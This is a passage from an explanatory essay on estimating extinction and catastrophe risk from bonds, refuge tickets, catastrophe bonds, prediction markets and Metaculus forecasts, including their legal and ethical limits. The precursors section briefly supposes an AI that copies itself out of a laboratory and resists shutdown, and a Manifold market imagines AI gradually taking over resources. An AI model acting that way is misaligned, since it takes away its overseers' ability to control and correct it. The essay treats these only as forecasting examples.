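If σ is 0.5, rising yields point to extinction when share prices fall and to a boom when they rise. If σ is 2, share prices fall whether investors expect extinction or a boom. This is why Chow and colleagues preferred to look at bonds alone.

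Shares in AI companies should respond more strongly to a boom, because those companies could capture an unusually large part of the gains. However, an AI that kills everyone in 2045 might be extremely profitable before then, so investors who expected this could rationally bid up the shares now and hope to sell in time. A high price would therefore show that investors expected powerful AI, whether or not they expected to survive it.

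Company spending has a similar limitation. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on investment in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, so their managers presumably expect a boom. But a manager who also feared extinction might invest just as much, since bankruptcy would matter only if humanity survived.

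Comparing AI shares with bonds would remove the hazard rate, for the same reason that it drops out of the ratio between two bonds. An investor could use this comparison to estimate how much profit people expect if the world survives, then subtract the corresponding growth from the bond yield and attribute the remainder to fear of extinction. But the remainder would also reflect impatience, uncertainty, government borrowing and any error in σ. The method also can't distinguish extinction from a paradise in which money is useless.

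So far, bond yields and share prices together don't fit either explanation. Yields fell around the 30 model releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting movement in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or in the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several of the leading AI companies. Growing fear of extinction should have raised yields and lowered share prices. The flat share prices are also some evidence against Maresca's and Caballero's explanations, in which good news about AI makes shareholders richer.

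## Contracts that pay before the end: shelter tickets and smaller disasters

Bonds and winnings from bets are worthless after an extinction, so Hanson looked for something that people could trade today and would still want just before a catastrophe. In a 2008 conference talk, he proposed tickets to a disaster shelter, an idea he admitted was sillier than anything in his chapter on the subject.

### What a ticket buys

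A *refuge ticket* is a tradable right to a place in a disaster shelter on a given date. Hanson's *Refuge Markets* (2008) describes a hypothetical refuge hidden in a mine and stocked with years of food and power. Forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers live there, along with ten technicians and thirty amateurs. The tickets are for the amateurs' places. To keep out pandemics, the refuge opens only every six months, for supplies and new residents. If no disaster strikes during their stay, the amateurs go home.

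Elena, the pessimist, gained nothing by holding a YES contract until the deadline, but a place in a refuge might save her life, so she has a reason to buy a ticket and keep it. She can also sell it at a profit if other people become frightened. Resale works better here than in an extinction market because the last buyer moves into the refuge, so the ticket keeps its value until it is too late to get there.

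Hanson mainly wanted to find out which situations are dangerous, so he proposed tickets that are valid only if some event occurs first. For example, a ticket might admit its holder to a shelter on a certain date only if the United States and Russia had just broken off diplomatic relations. Its price would rise with both the chance of a break and the chance that a disaster would follow.

### Refuges and resorts

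The price of a refuge ticket also depends on interest rates, how rich people are and the local economy. To remove these influences, Hanson paired each refuge with a *resort* that is equally spartan but offers little protection. *Compare Refuge, Resort*, his later version of the plan, suggests a cheap hotel near an airport with a refuge dug below it. He estimated that a shelter for 36 people, with supplies for four years, would cost about $2 million. Traders would exchange refuge tickets directly for resort tickets, and the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would measure the danger.

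Suppose tickets for one week in June 2030 trade at these invented prices:

| Situation | Resort ticket | Refuge ticket | Resort tickets per refuge ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $200 | $260 | 1.3 |
| Interest rates rise | $180 | $234 | 1.3 |
| Everyone gets richer | $300 | $390 | 1.3 |
| The risk of disaster doubles | $200 | $320 | 1.6 |

A refuge ticket gives its holder everything a resort ticket does, plus a chance of being saved. Let v be what an ordinary week in either place is worth on the day, and B what it is worth to be inside when disaster strikes. Let p be the chance of such a disaster that week, and h the chance that the refuge honours the ticket. The ratio is then

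R = 1 + hpB / v

Interest rates reduce the price of both tickets in the same proportion, so they don't affect the ratio of the two prices. Wealth doesn't affect it either, provided B and v grow in the same proportion. If people pay much more for safety as they get richer, but no more for a cheap hotel, the ratio will rise even though the danger hasn't changed.

Converting the ratio into a probability requires a value for B. At a ratio of 1.3 and $200 for an ordinary week, the protection is worth $60. If a place in the refuge during a disaster is worth $1 million, and the refuge is certain to honour the ticket, the chance of a disaster is 0.006% for the week, or about 0.3% a year. If the place is worth $10 million, the chance is a tenth of that. A commenter on Hanson's later post objected that such prices reflect the end of the world "plus a lot of other stuff". This objection is a good reason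 to distrust the 0.3%, but it matters less for changes in the ratio. When the ratio goes from 1.3 to 1.6, the part above 1 doubles, so the risk has doubled whatever the value of B, as long as h, B and v have stayed the same.

Hanson thought the tickets would be most useful for comparing policies. Suppose a government is considering geo-engineering, such as cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. One set of refuge and resort tickets is valid only if the programme has begun by 2028, and another only if it hasn't. If the ratio is 1.2 with the programme and 1.5 without it, traders expect 60% less risk if it goes ahead. The programme itself may not be the reason they expect less, though. A government might start one only if the climate was already becoming dangerous, and then the ratio could be higher with the programme even if it reduced the risk.

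### Would the refuge let anyone in?

One reader of *Refuge Markets* thought that if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations, those in power would confiscate the tickets, and judges might not prioritize enforcing contracts. The shelter guards might also prefer to admit their own families.

Hanson replied in the later post that prices are useful as long as there is a substantial chance of admission. If traders expect half of all tickets to be honoured, the 1.3 in the example becomes 1.15 and the 1.6 becomes 1.3, so the second figure still indicates twice the danger of the first. A comparison of policies is misleading only if the policy itself changes the chance of admission, and he asked what policy could plausibly do that. A law allowing the government to seize private shelters might do so. If it lowered the chance of admission from 80% to 40%, prices would indicate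 half the danger even if the law left the danger unchanged.

This is a good answer for geo-engineering but not for the reader's example, because confiscation is most likely in the same crises that make a refuge worth having. If a break in relations makes disaster ten times as likely but cuts the chance of admission to a fifth of what it was, the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1 only doubles.

Ticket holders may also fail to reach the shelter. Hanson suggested selling several tickets for each place, in order of priority, so that second-priority holders get any places the first group leaves empty. The combined price of all the tickets for a place should then depend less on the risk that a holder gets stuck on the way.

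He had no solution for changes in supply. If a developer opens a second refuge nearby, the ratio will fall even though disaster is no less likely. Small refuges are also a problem. With 36 places, the 36th-highest bidder sets the price on the day, and in a large city that person will be unusually rich or unusually frightened. Clara, who thinks the danger is slight, can sell tickets she doesn't own, but she must buy them back from people like Elena before the date.

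Finally, the ratio covers only disasters in which a refuge greatly improves the holder's chance of survival. People don't need one in a mild disaster, and it may not save them from the worst. If traders expected a hostile AI to hunt down everyone underground, they would pay no more for the refuge than for the resort. A ratio of 1 could therefore mean that they feel safe or that they see no point in hiding. Hanson proposed building refuges of several strengths, so that the gaps between their prices would show how severe a disaster people expected. Those prices still wouldn't cover disasters too severe for the strongest refuge. However, bond investors would treat a future in which AI makes everyone rich much like extinction, whereas such a future gives nobody a reason to buy a place in a refuge.

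Hanson did not expect ticket sales to cover the cost. Someone would have to subsidise the scheme for the information it produced and for the better chance that some people would survive.

### Betting on near misses

Stuart Armstrong raises a different objection in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* (futarchy is Hanson's proposal to choose government policies using prediction markets). Someone who rationally bets on an existential risk makes money only if the disaster happens. Armstrong accepts that refuge tickets might solve the problem of collecting, but he worries that the market still won't correct errors in both directions. Markets become accurate because people who are wrong lose money. Here, people who greatly overestimate the risk gradually lose what they have, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster comes, and even then only if refuges honour their tickets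 and those left outside fare worse.

Resale weakens the claim about profit, since Elena can sell her ticket after a scare, but it doesn't correct traders who misjudge the risk. If the true risk is 1% a year, there is a 61% chance that fifty years will pass without a disaster. In that case, traders who put the risk at 0.01% a year will have done better than traders who got it right.

Armstrong therefore suggests markets on near misses, an idea he had heard elsewhere. His examples are a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and the rates of nuclear and biotech accidents. These events happen repeatedly and people survive them, so both optimists and pessimists would lose money when they were wrong.

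To estimate the risk of a disaster from near misses, a forecaster also needs to know how often a near miss becomes a disaster. For meteors, this rate comes mostly from geometry. The distance to the Moon is about sixty times the Earth's radius, so a circle reaching to the Moon has about 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc. Roughly one in 3,600 of the meteors that cross that circle should hit the Earth, or somewhat more because gravity pulls them in. There is no similar calculation for wars. Even if a market correctly forecasts one serious clash between nuclear powers every ten years, the risk of nuclear war from such clashes could be 1% a year, if one in ten escalates, or 0.1%, if one in a hundred does. The market corrects the forecast of clashes, but forecasters still have to judge the escalation rate.

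### From ten million deaths to everyone

Investors already trade on large disasters that leave survivors. Pietruska's *Catastrophe markets* traces catastrophe bonds to Hurricane Andrew, which bankrupted eleven US insurance companies in 1992. The buyer lends money to an insurer at a high interest rate, and the insurer keeps some or all of the money if an earthquake or hurricane passes a stated threshold. The market reached a record $45 billion by 2024, and investors earned 20% in 2023 and 18% in 2024.

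Suppose a one-year catastrophe bond pays 12%, a safe loan pays 4%, and the investor loses everything if the disaster happens. The bond matches the safe loan on average if the chance of disaster is about 7%. Investors want some reward for taking the risk, so they probably believe the chance is lower. Insurers accept the bad odds because a dollar is worth more to them after a hurricane than before it, which means k is above 1.

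Contracts on larger disasters could, in principle, form a series, with one for at least a million deaths, another for at least ten million, and so on. A forecaster could then extend the series to extinction. The usual tool is a *power law*, under which each tenfold increase in the death toll divides the probability by the same number:

P(at least x deaths) = P(at least 10 million deaths) × (10 million / x)^α

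The exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly larger disasters become less likely. Suppose a market puts the chance of a disaster that kills at least ten million people by 2050 at 10%. Killing all eight billion would take a disaster 800 times as large, which gives these estimates:

| α | Chance that a disaster of one size is at least ten times larger | Implied chance of 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
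| 0.25 | 56% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.35% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.013% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 0.0004% |

The highest estimate is more than 4,000 times the lowest, although all four begin with the same 10%.

The exponent could be estimated from the prices of two contracts. If a contract on at least a million deaths trades at 20 cents and one on at least ten million trades at 10 cents, α is about 0.3 and the implied chance of extinction is 1.3%. If the second contract trades at 7 cents instead, the implied chance is 0.3%, and at 13 cents it is 3.7%. Fees, lock-up costs and the popularity of long shots can easily move a price by 3 cents in either direction, and over that range the estimate varies elevenfold.

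The formula also assumes that killing the last survivors is no harder than killing anyone else. A plague that kills 99% of humanity leaves 80 million people, many of them perhaps on islands or in remote valleys that the infection hasn't reached. A power law fitted to smaller wars and plagues could therefore overestimate the chance of extinction.

Estimating extinction risk from markets on smaller disasters could make extinction from AI look far too unlikely, because the worst case may have a different cause from the smaller ones. When Yudkowsky objected that most disasters large enough to settle Manifold's 5% market would kill everyone, another user asked why his model had the death toll jump from nobody to everybody. Someone in the same discussion thought that half a billion deaths would most likely come from a person using a weaker AI to create a pandemic. If so, the price for that outcome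 mostly reflects the risk of bioterrorism and very little of the risk from an AI with aims of its own.

Market prices would not show the jump either. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of causing a smaller disaster with at least ten million deaths. The chance of at least ten million deaths is then 11%, but buyers of that contract can collect only if the smaller disaster happens, so they will pay about 1 cent. Extrapolating from that price with an α of 0.5 gives a 0.035% chance of extinction, which is nearly 300 times too low.

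### Polymarket's contracts on a nuclear explosion

The closest thing to a real-money market on a global catastrophe was Polymarket's "Nuclear weapon detonation by…?", which had deadlines of 31 March, 30 June and 31 December 2026. In early March, Polymarket posted on X that the chance of a detonation by the end of the year was 22%. It removed the market within hours of posting this and also deleted the post, according to HODLFM's *Polymarket archives nuclear detonation market*.

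*Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (The Block, 2026) reports that at least $650,000 was traded, while *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* (404 Media) reports nearly $1 million. The contract with the March deadline alone had 1,014 traders and $761,000 in trades.

Polymarket had run similar contracts before. AlienWP's *Polymarket pulls nuclear war betting markets after backlash* reports that the 2023 version reached 19% and that the 2025 version traded near 12%, with more than $1.7 million in bets. Both settled as NO. That is weak evidence that the prices were too high, because if 19% and 12% had been the true probabilities, there would still have been a 71% chance of both contracts settling as NO.

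The cost of waiting can't explain a price of 22%, because a skeptic who bought NO for 78 cents in March would have earned 28% by the end of the year. The settlement terms may explain more. According to Struct's *Nuclear weapon detonation by March 31*, any successful nuclear explosion on Earth or in space counted, including tests and accidents, but a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, did not. A contract on these terms would have settled as YES in 2017 because North Korea tested a bomb that year, even though no one used a nuclear weapon in an attack.

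Traders therefore had at least three events to consider: a test, a limited attack and a full nuclear war. YES buyers could expect to spend their winnings after a test, but after a full war they might have no working bank, exchange or internet connection. The price therefore gave the most weight to a test and the least to a full war, which is the event relevant to extinction risk.

Polymarket did not formally explain the removal. Daily Dot's *Polymarket removed nuclear detonation prediction* recounts that some critics found the bet callous, particularly after people had wagered on strikes against Iran in which hundreds died. Others warned that people with secret knowledge of military plans could profit. Besides closing the market, Polymarket archived its page, which makes it harder to study what traders thought. Many older bets were left on the site.

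### What US law allows

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchanges that sell event contracts to the public. In 2010 Congress empowered it to block contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them "contrary to the public interest". The CFTC's 2011 rule was stricter, stating that exchanges "shall not list" such contracts (Milbank, *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets*, 2026). The law firm Cahill notes that the rule neither defined the categories nor required the public-interest analysis that the statute calls for, and that nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute.

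On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a replacement for its 2011 rule. The new rule ends the automatic ban on contracts on war, terrorism and assassination, but the CFTC expects to find them contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The CFTC must start a review within ten days of a contract's listing and has ninety days to decide. If it issues no order in that time, the exchange may keep the contract. The new rule takes effect sixty days after publication in the Federal Register, and the 2011 rule applies until then.

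Under the proposal that the CFTC published in June in the Federal Register (2026), whether a contract involves war or assassination depends on how it settles. A contract on a Russian missile strike on Kyiv involves war, but a contract on oil passing $120 a barrel doesn't, even if a war pushes up the price. The proposal treats vague wording strictly, so a contract on whether a president leaves office involves assassination unless its terms exclude that way of leaving.

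By this reasoning, a contract on the death of a tenth of humanity involves war, because a war could settle it. An exchange could avoid the problem by excluding deaths from war and terrorism, but the contract would then no longer cover some of the most likely causes. Contracts limited to asteroids, volcanoes or natural pandemics don't fall into any of the listed categories. The law has no category for death itself, although contracts on murder fall under illegal activity.

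The CFTC might regulate refuge tickets, although Hanson thought they would escape anti-gambling laws because they are futures on a physical service. Almost any contract whose payment or delivery depends on an event with economic consequences is a *swap* under federal law, and a ticket valid only after a break with Russia seems to fit that description.

Critics wanted stricter rules. In April, eight senators asked the CFTC to ban all contracts on war, military action and terrorism. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accuses industry-friendly regulators of misapplying the statute. The Coalition for Prediction Markets, an industry group, favoured judging contracts individually, arguing that the statute requires a specific finding about the public interest and that an automatic ban therefore goes further than Congress authorised.

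### Do such bets reward people for causing harm?

This argument ended a US government plan for a prediction market in 2003. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had funded the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped design, to forecast political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. Its website showed sample contracts on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project as a market for betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone had traded.

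The worry returned in January 2025, when Polymarket offered bets on the Los Angeles wildfires. One user commented that someone who bet against containment would have a direct financial reason to commit arson. Another replied that most markets are too big for an average person to influence. That may be true of nuclear explosions, but one person can spread a wildfire. Pietruska reports that Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, stressed how small these "arson markets" were when asked about them. A small market limits what an arsonist can win, but also what a well-informed forecaster can earn by correcting the price.

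Traders who bet on extinction have no financial incentive to cause it, because they could not collect. The incentive to cause a disaster grows as the disaster becomes easier to survive, because the culprit is also more likely to live to spend the winnings. Contracts on Armstrong's near misses are especially vulnerable, because an employee could cause a minor laboratory accident far more easily than a pandemic and then be paid for it.

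Defenders can point out that ordinary markets already offer larger rewards. Someone who knew a war was about to begin could buy oil, in a market far bigger than any Polymarket has run on nuclear weapons. For war, the more realistic danger is that officials will bet on what they know. Their trades would make the price more accurate but could also warn an enemy of an attack. By June 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills against such insider trading, but none had become law, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*.

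Other critics object to these bets even if no bettor influences the outcome. Senator Chris Murphy said, "People shouldn't be rooting for people to die because they placed a bet." Boyd (2026), in *What's Wrong with Betting on Death and Destruction?*, replies that someone can bet on a disaster because it seems likely, without wanting it. People also bet against nuclear war, and they can hardly be hoping for deaths. Boyd still finds something wrong with both sides of the bet. He draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should use other people merely as a means, but concedes that the principle, taken strictly, might also condemn a bet on a basketball game. Finally, he objects that the bettor is callous, because he treats the lives at stake as valuable only for the money to be made from them.

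That describes some of the wildfire traders, one of whom wrote that he could "do markets like this all day", but it fits others less well. Pietruska imagines an uninsured homeowner who bets that the fire will spread, so that a payout would cover part of the loss. An insurer that issues a catastrophe bond does much the same thing, and few people call it callous. Refuge tickets are even easier to defend, because the buyer is trying to stay alive.

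Boyd would remove contracts on nuclear weapons, hurricanes, earthquakes, volcanoes and pandemics. Forecasters would then lose contracts on most of the smaller disasters from which they might try to extrapolate.

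## Telling one catastrophe from another

If everyone died, Yudkowsky would not have to repay Caplan and government bonds would be worthless, whether the cause was a plague or a hostile AI. The odds on such a bet and the price of bonds can reflect the total risk of extinction, but they don't show where it comes from, which anyone trying to reduce the risk also needs to know.

### The same price for different dangers

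Suppose the hazard rate for extinction is 0.3% a year from AI, 0.1% from pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war, or 0.5% in total. The chance of extinction within fifty years is then about 22%. Traders betting on a generic apocalypse care only about the total. They would offer the same price if pandemics accounted for 0.3% and AI for 0.1%, or if the whole 0.5% came from something nobody had thought of. Part of the 0.5% could even be the chance of a transformation that makes everyone rich, which moves bond yields in much the same way as extinction.

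The split matters because pandemics and wars call for different measures, such as vaccines and arms treaties. Suppose a programme of vaccines and early detection would halve the hazard from pandemics. If that hazard is 0.1% a year, the programme lowers the fifty-year risk of extinction from 22.2% to 20.2%. If it is 0.3%, the risk falls to 16.1%, a benefit three times as large. The market price before the programme starts is the same in both cases.

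Eliminating one cause also lowers the total risk by less than that cause's own probability. On the original figures, AI has about a 13.3% chance of ending humanity within fifty years, and pandemics and nuclear war have a 4.4% chance each. Eliminating pandemics would lower the total by only 4.0 percentage points, because in some of the futures where a pandemic would have ended humanity, AI or nuclear war would do so later in the period.

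Prices for several dates would show whether traders expect the total risk to rise or fall, but not whether a rise in the 2030s would come from AI or from an arms race. Watching how a price reacts to news about one danger is more promising, though the reaction can be hard to interpret. Bond yields, for example, fell around the releases of new AI models, and economists still disagree about why.

### A separate contract for each cause

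An exchange could sell separate contracts on extinction by AI, extinction by pandemic and so on. Manifold already has several on AI. But a YES buyer can't collect after extinction, whatever the cause, so a trader can push the price of each contract towards zero by selling it.

Contracts on global catastrophes that leave survivors avoid this, but their prices can rank the causes in the wrong order. Suppose the probabilities of 13.3% for AI and 4.4% each for pandemics and nuclear war apply to catastrophes of this kind. A pandemic leaves banks and power stations standing, so a dollar might keep 80% of its value afterwards, compared with 30% after a nuclear war and 10% after an AI catastrophe. YES buyers would then pay up to 3.5 cents for the pandemic contract and 1.3 cents for each of the others. If buyers set the prices, pandemics would look like the greatest danger, although AI is three times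 as likely to cause a catastrophe. Hanson's tickets to shelters of different strengths wouldn't help much, since they sort disasters by how hard they are to survive.

Causes also overlap. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, had seven members estimate how likely each of sixteen calamities was to kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. An event counted under every heading it fitted, so a biological weapon invented by an AI and used in a third world war would count three times. The sixteen probabilities add up to about 98%, or nearly one expected "yes" per decade, but that isn't the chance of at least one calamity. That chance would be about 61% if the causes were independent and a third world war counted only as a war.

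The forecasters weren't always sure which category an event belonged in. One put the chance of a war on this scale at about 60% if superintelligent AI arrives within ten years and 25% if it doesn't. A commenter under the AI heading was unsure whether wars caused by AI count there. On Manifold, the commenter who thought AI would most plausibly kill half a billion people through a pandemic asked whether that would even count.

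An exchange could assign each disaster a single cause, but the choice would often be arbitrary. If an AI designs a virus and a terrorist releases it, both are necessary for the disaster. The alternative is to let contracts overlap and correct for the double counting. Suppose AI designs the virus in half of all the pandemics in the fifty-year example. The AI contract then covers a hazard of 0.35% a year, and the pandemic contract still covers 0.1%. With nuclear war, the three hazards add up to 0.55%, although the true total is 0.5%. The exchange could estimate the 0.05% to subtract by adding a contract on pandemics designed by AI. However, three causes can combine in seven ways and ten causes in 1,023, which is far too many for traders to follow.

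For someone choosing what to fund, the double counting is partly justified. Better control of AI and better vaccines could each prevent the same plague, so the risk of that plague is a reason to fund both. But adding the two risks together overstates the total, because it counts the plague twice.

Manifold's *Will climate change decimate humans before 2050?* shows how much the wording can matter. It stood at 8%, with 144 traders. The terms count chain reactions, such as drought that leads to famine or migration that leads to disease, and even a fall in births. Samotsvety's forecasters gave climate change only a 2.5% chance of killing a million people in a year within the decade. Manifold's question covers a longer period, but it requires a loss about 800 times as large. The broad terms probably explain some of the difference. The long wait may also keep the price high, because a trader who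 sells at 8% doesn't get the profit until 2050.

No list of causes is complete. Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 21% chance to calamities not on their list, almost as much as to war. An exchange could offer a contract on "anything else", but nobody could tell from a high price what to prevent.

### The Ragnarök questions

Metaculus has gone furthest in dividing the risk by cause, with its Ragnarök series of questions. The first, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), covers any fall of that size over five years or less. Others cover what will cause such a catastrophe, if one happens, and whether a catastrophe with that cause will kill at least 95% of humanity.

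For AI, the latest figures are 35% for a catastrophe on Metaculus, 25% for AI as its cause in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, and 30% for Metaculus' question on whether an AI catastrophe will reach 95%. The chance that all three happen is

0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 2.6%

The same calculation for the other causes gives the following results. The forecasts come from slightly different dates.

| Cause | Share of catastrophes | Chance of a catastrophe by 2100 | Chance that it reaches 95% | Chance of a 95% fall |
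|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 8.8% | 30% | 2.6% |
| Biotechnology | 23% | 8.1% | 7% | 0.56% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 7.7% | 5% | 0.39% |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 7.2% | 23.9% | 1.7% |
| Climate change or geo-engineering | 10% | 3.5% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 3.2% | no question | – |
| Nanotechnology | 2% | 0.7% | 48% | 0.34% |

AI and nuclear war look about equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI is nearly seven times as likely to kill almost everyone. The difference comes entirely from the chance that a catastrophe that has killed a tenth of humanity goes on to kill 95%, which Metaculus forecasters put at only 5% for nuclear war. A charity trying to prevent any large disaster could reasonably divide its money between the two, while one that cared only about extinction would favour work on AI risk.

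That last step is also unstable. The median on Metaculus's AI question was 57% when 230 people had answered, with a range from 24% to 88%. It is now 30%, with 309 answers. The older figure would nearly double the 2.6%, to 5.0%, and Jack's 75%, from the same question, would raise it to 6.6%.

Some of the other rows depend on very few people. "Other risks" contributes the second-largest chance of a 95% fall, but only 33 people answered Tamay's question on its share, compared with 468 for AI. Metaculus had 83 answers about severity for nanotechnology.

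The shares in the table add up to about 112%. Careless forecasting could cause this, but it could also happen when each forecaster's shares add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters consider only AI, plague and war, and each assigns 50% to two of them and 0% to the third, choosing a different pair. The median share for each cause is then 50%, so the three medians add up to 150%.

Multiplying medians causes another problem when the same people are more worried at every step. Suppose half the forecasters answer the three AI questions with 20%, 10% and 10%, and the other half with 50%, 40% and 50%. The midpoints are 35%, 25% and 30%, the same as Metaculus's figures, and their product is 2.6%. But multiplying each half's own answers gives a 0.2% chance of a 95% fall from AI for the calmer half and 10% for the more worried half, an average of 5.1%. Metaculus could avoid this error by multiplying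 each person's answers before combining them, if the same people answered all the questions.

Forecasters also have little reason to take care with the later steps. A conditional question normally lapses if its condition isn't met. By the community's figures, there is a 91% chance that no AI catastrophe will occur by 2100, in which case nobody will score the question about its severity. If one does occur and kills 95% of humanity, the 400 million or so survivors are unlikely to score old forecasts.

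### Betting on how everyone dies

Some Manifold markets take extinction as given and let traders bet on its cause. In Kendiukhov's "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?", the leading answer was a "slow squeeze" in which AI gradually takes over resources, and an engineered pandemic ranked second. These answers would be useful if they were reliable, because vaccines might help against a pandemic but not against a squeeze.

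No trader can collect on the condition stated, though. If AI kills everyone, the winners are dead. If it doesn't, the question has no answer, and the natural ruling is to refund the bets. Someone who holds a contract to the end therefore gains nothing from being right. Because this applies to both sides, the price isn't pulled towards zero as it is in a direct extinction market. But the only reward for thinking about the answer is the chance to resell the contract to someone with a stronger opinion.

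Kendiukhov opened a companion market, *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, with careful rules. If an AI designed by another AI kills everyone, for example, the blame goes to whoever made the last human-designed system in the chain. Anthropic stood at 55%, OpenAI at 48% and Google DeepMind at 35%. Several answers can be correct, and all thirteen together came to 365%, which would mean that three or four of the listed culprits shared the blame on average. Only nine people had traded, and Kendiukhov had named Anthropic as his own guess while the market was still empty, so its lead may reflect little more than one person's view. Another user has opened a market on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would settle the relevant markets correctly.

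Traders can collect their winnings if a market is conditional on survival. In Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, traders gave a 42% chance to an AI winter (a long slump in AI development), 30% to benign superintelligence and 15% to an international moratorium. Someone will still have to decide in 2035 why humanity survived. The market is also based on the assumption that continued AI development would have caused a catastrophe by default, so a trader who thinks AI was never dangerous has no obvious answer except "Other".

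### Precursors that people can observe

A precursor is an earlier event that makes a catastrophe more likely and that people can observe and survive. Traders can bet on it and collect. If A is the precursor and C the catastrophe, then

P(C) = P(A) × P(C if A) + P(not A) × P(C if not A)

Suppose traders see a 20% chance that, by 2030, an AI will copy itself out of a laboratory and resist attempts to shut it down. They put the chance of an eventual AI catastrophe at 15% if this happens and 5% if it doesn't, which gives an overall estimate of 7% (0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5%). In 2030 the estimate should move to 15% or 5%, depending on what happened. Traders can then check the 20% forecast against the outcome, but the 15% and 5% will still be opinions about whether AI will end the world.

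More than half of the 7% comes from futures without the warning. For AI, then, a market on precursors can miss much of the danger even if its prices are perfect. Nuclear war is different because it can't happen unless somebody uses a nuclear weapon, so the second term of the sum is zero. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that somebody will detonate one as an act of war by 2050 at 28%. The chance by 2100 must be at least as high, so the table's 7.7% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 implies that the first use would lead to such a catastrophe at most about 28% of the time.

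Forecasters first have to find precursors worth asking about. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, asked 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists to help find them. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the study's "ultimate question" was whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. Metaculus then published the four most informative nearer-term questions, along with forecasts of the ultimate question given a YES or NO answer to each. In a similar survey on nuclear war, presented at Harvard's Belfer Center, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of one killing at least ten million people by 2045, and how particular geopolitical events would change that chance.

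Forecasters can add up the risk across several precursors only if no two of them can happen together. Otherwise the sum counts the same futures more than once, as happens with overlapping contracts. With four precursors that can occur in any combination, a complete sum needs sixteen conditional forecasts.

### A conditional price is not an effect

If catastrophe is more likely after a certain event, preventing the event may seem an obvious way to reduce the risk. But, as with Hanson's tickets on geo-engineering, the event and the catastrophe may have a common cause. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, invents an American election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush to show this. Traders are betting on whether North Korea will attack an American city with a nuclear weapon. They know that a rebellion may overthrow Kim Jong Un, and that the future will take one of seven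 equally likely courses:

| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim stays in power | 2 futures, 1 with an attack | 2 futures, 1 with an attack |
| Rebels overthrow Kim | 1 future, no attack | 2 futures, no attack |
| Chance of an attack | 1 in 3 | 1 in 4 |

A market that refunds bets if the named candidate loses would price an attack at 33 cents under Clinton and 25 cents under Bush. But the example stipulates that changing the winner would change nothing else in any of the seven futures, so the chance of an attack is 2 in 7 whichever candidate the voters choose. Clinton's price is higher only because she wins more often in the futures where Kim survives. Voters who saw the two prices might wrongly conclude that Bush was safer.

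The same conditional prices still give the correct total risk. Clinton wins in three of the seven futures and Bush in four, so the total is 3/7 × 1/3 + 4/7 × 1/4, which is 2/7. A forecaster who only wants the total can use conditional prices without considering causes, but a government deciding what to do about the risk has to consider them.

Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* gives a real example from 2022. Play-money prices implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought the chance was probably higher with a no-fly zone because the zone would lead to clashes and then escalation. But declaring one would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and such leaders might have taken other dangerous steps. NATO never declared the zone,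 so nobody could test the 18% forecast.

A market can correct for a common cause by pricing each possibility separately. In the election example, the chance of an attack is one half if Kim stays and zero if he falls, whoever wins. Weighting these by the 4 in 7 chance that he stays gives a 2 in 7 chance of an attack under either candidate. But traders would have to agree on what the common causes are, and ten yes-or-no causes would require pricing 1,024 combinations for each candidate.

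Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem either. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight describes a market on two coins, in which the organisers flip the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Traders should pay more for B, because if others discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the organisers will refund bets on it. When Bolton Bailey ran this as an experiment, traders bid B well above A.

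In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are biased but attributes the bias to information that arrives after people trade and before anyone decides. He proposes announcing the timing of a decision shortly beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. This works in the election example if everyone knows Kim's fate before the last trades, since the two prices are then equal. It is harder to arrange in a nuclear crisis, when a president may have secret intelligence and only minutes to decide.

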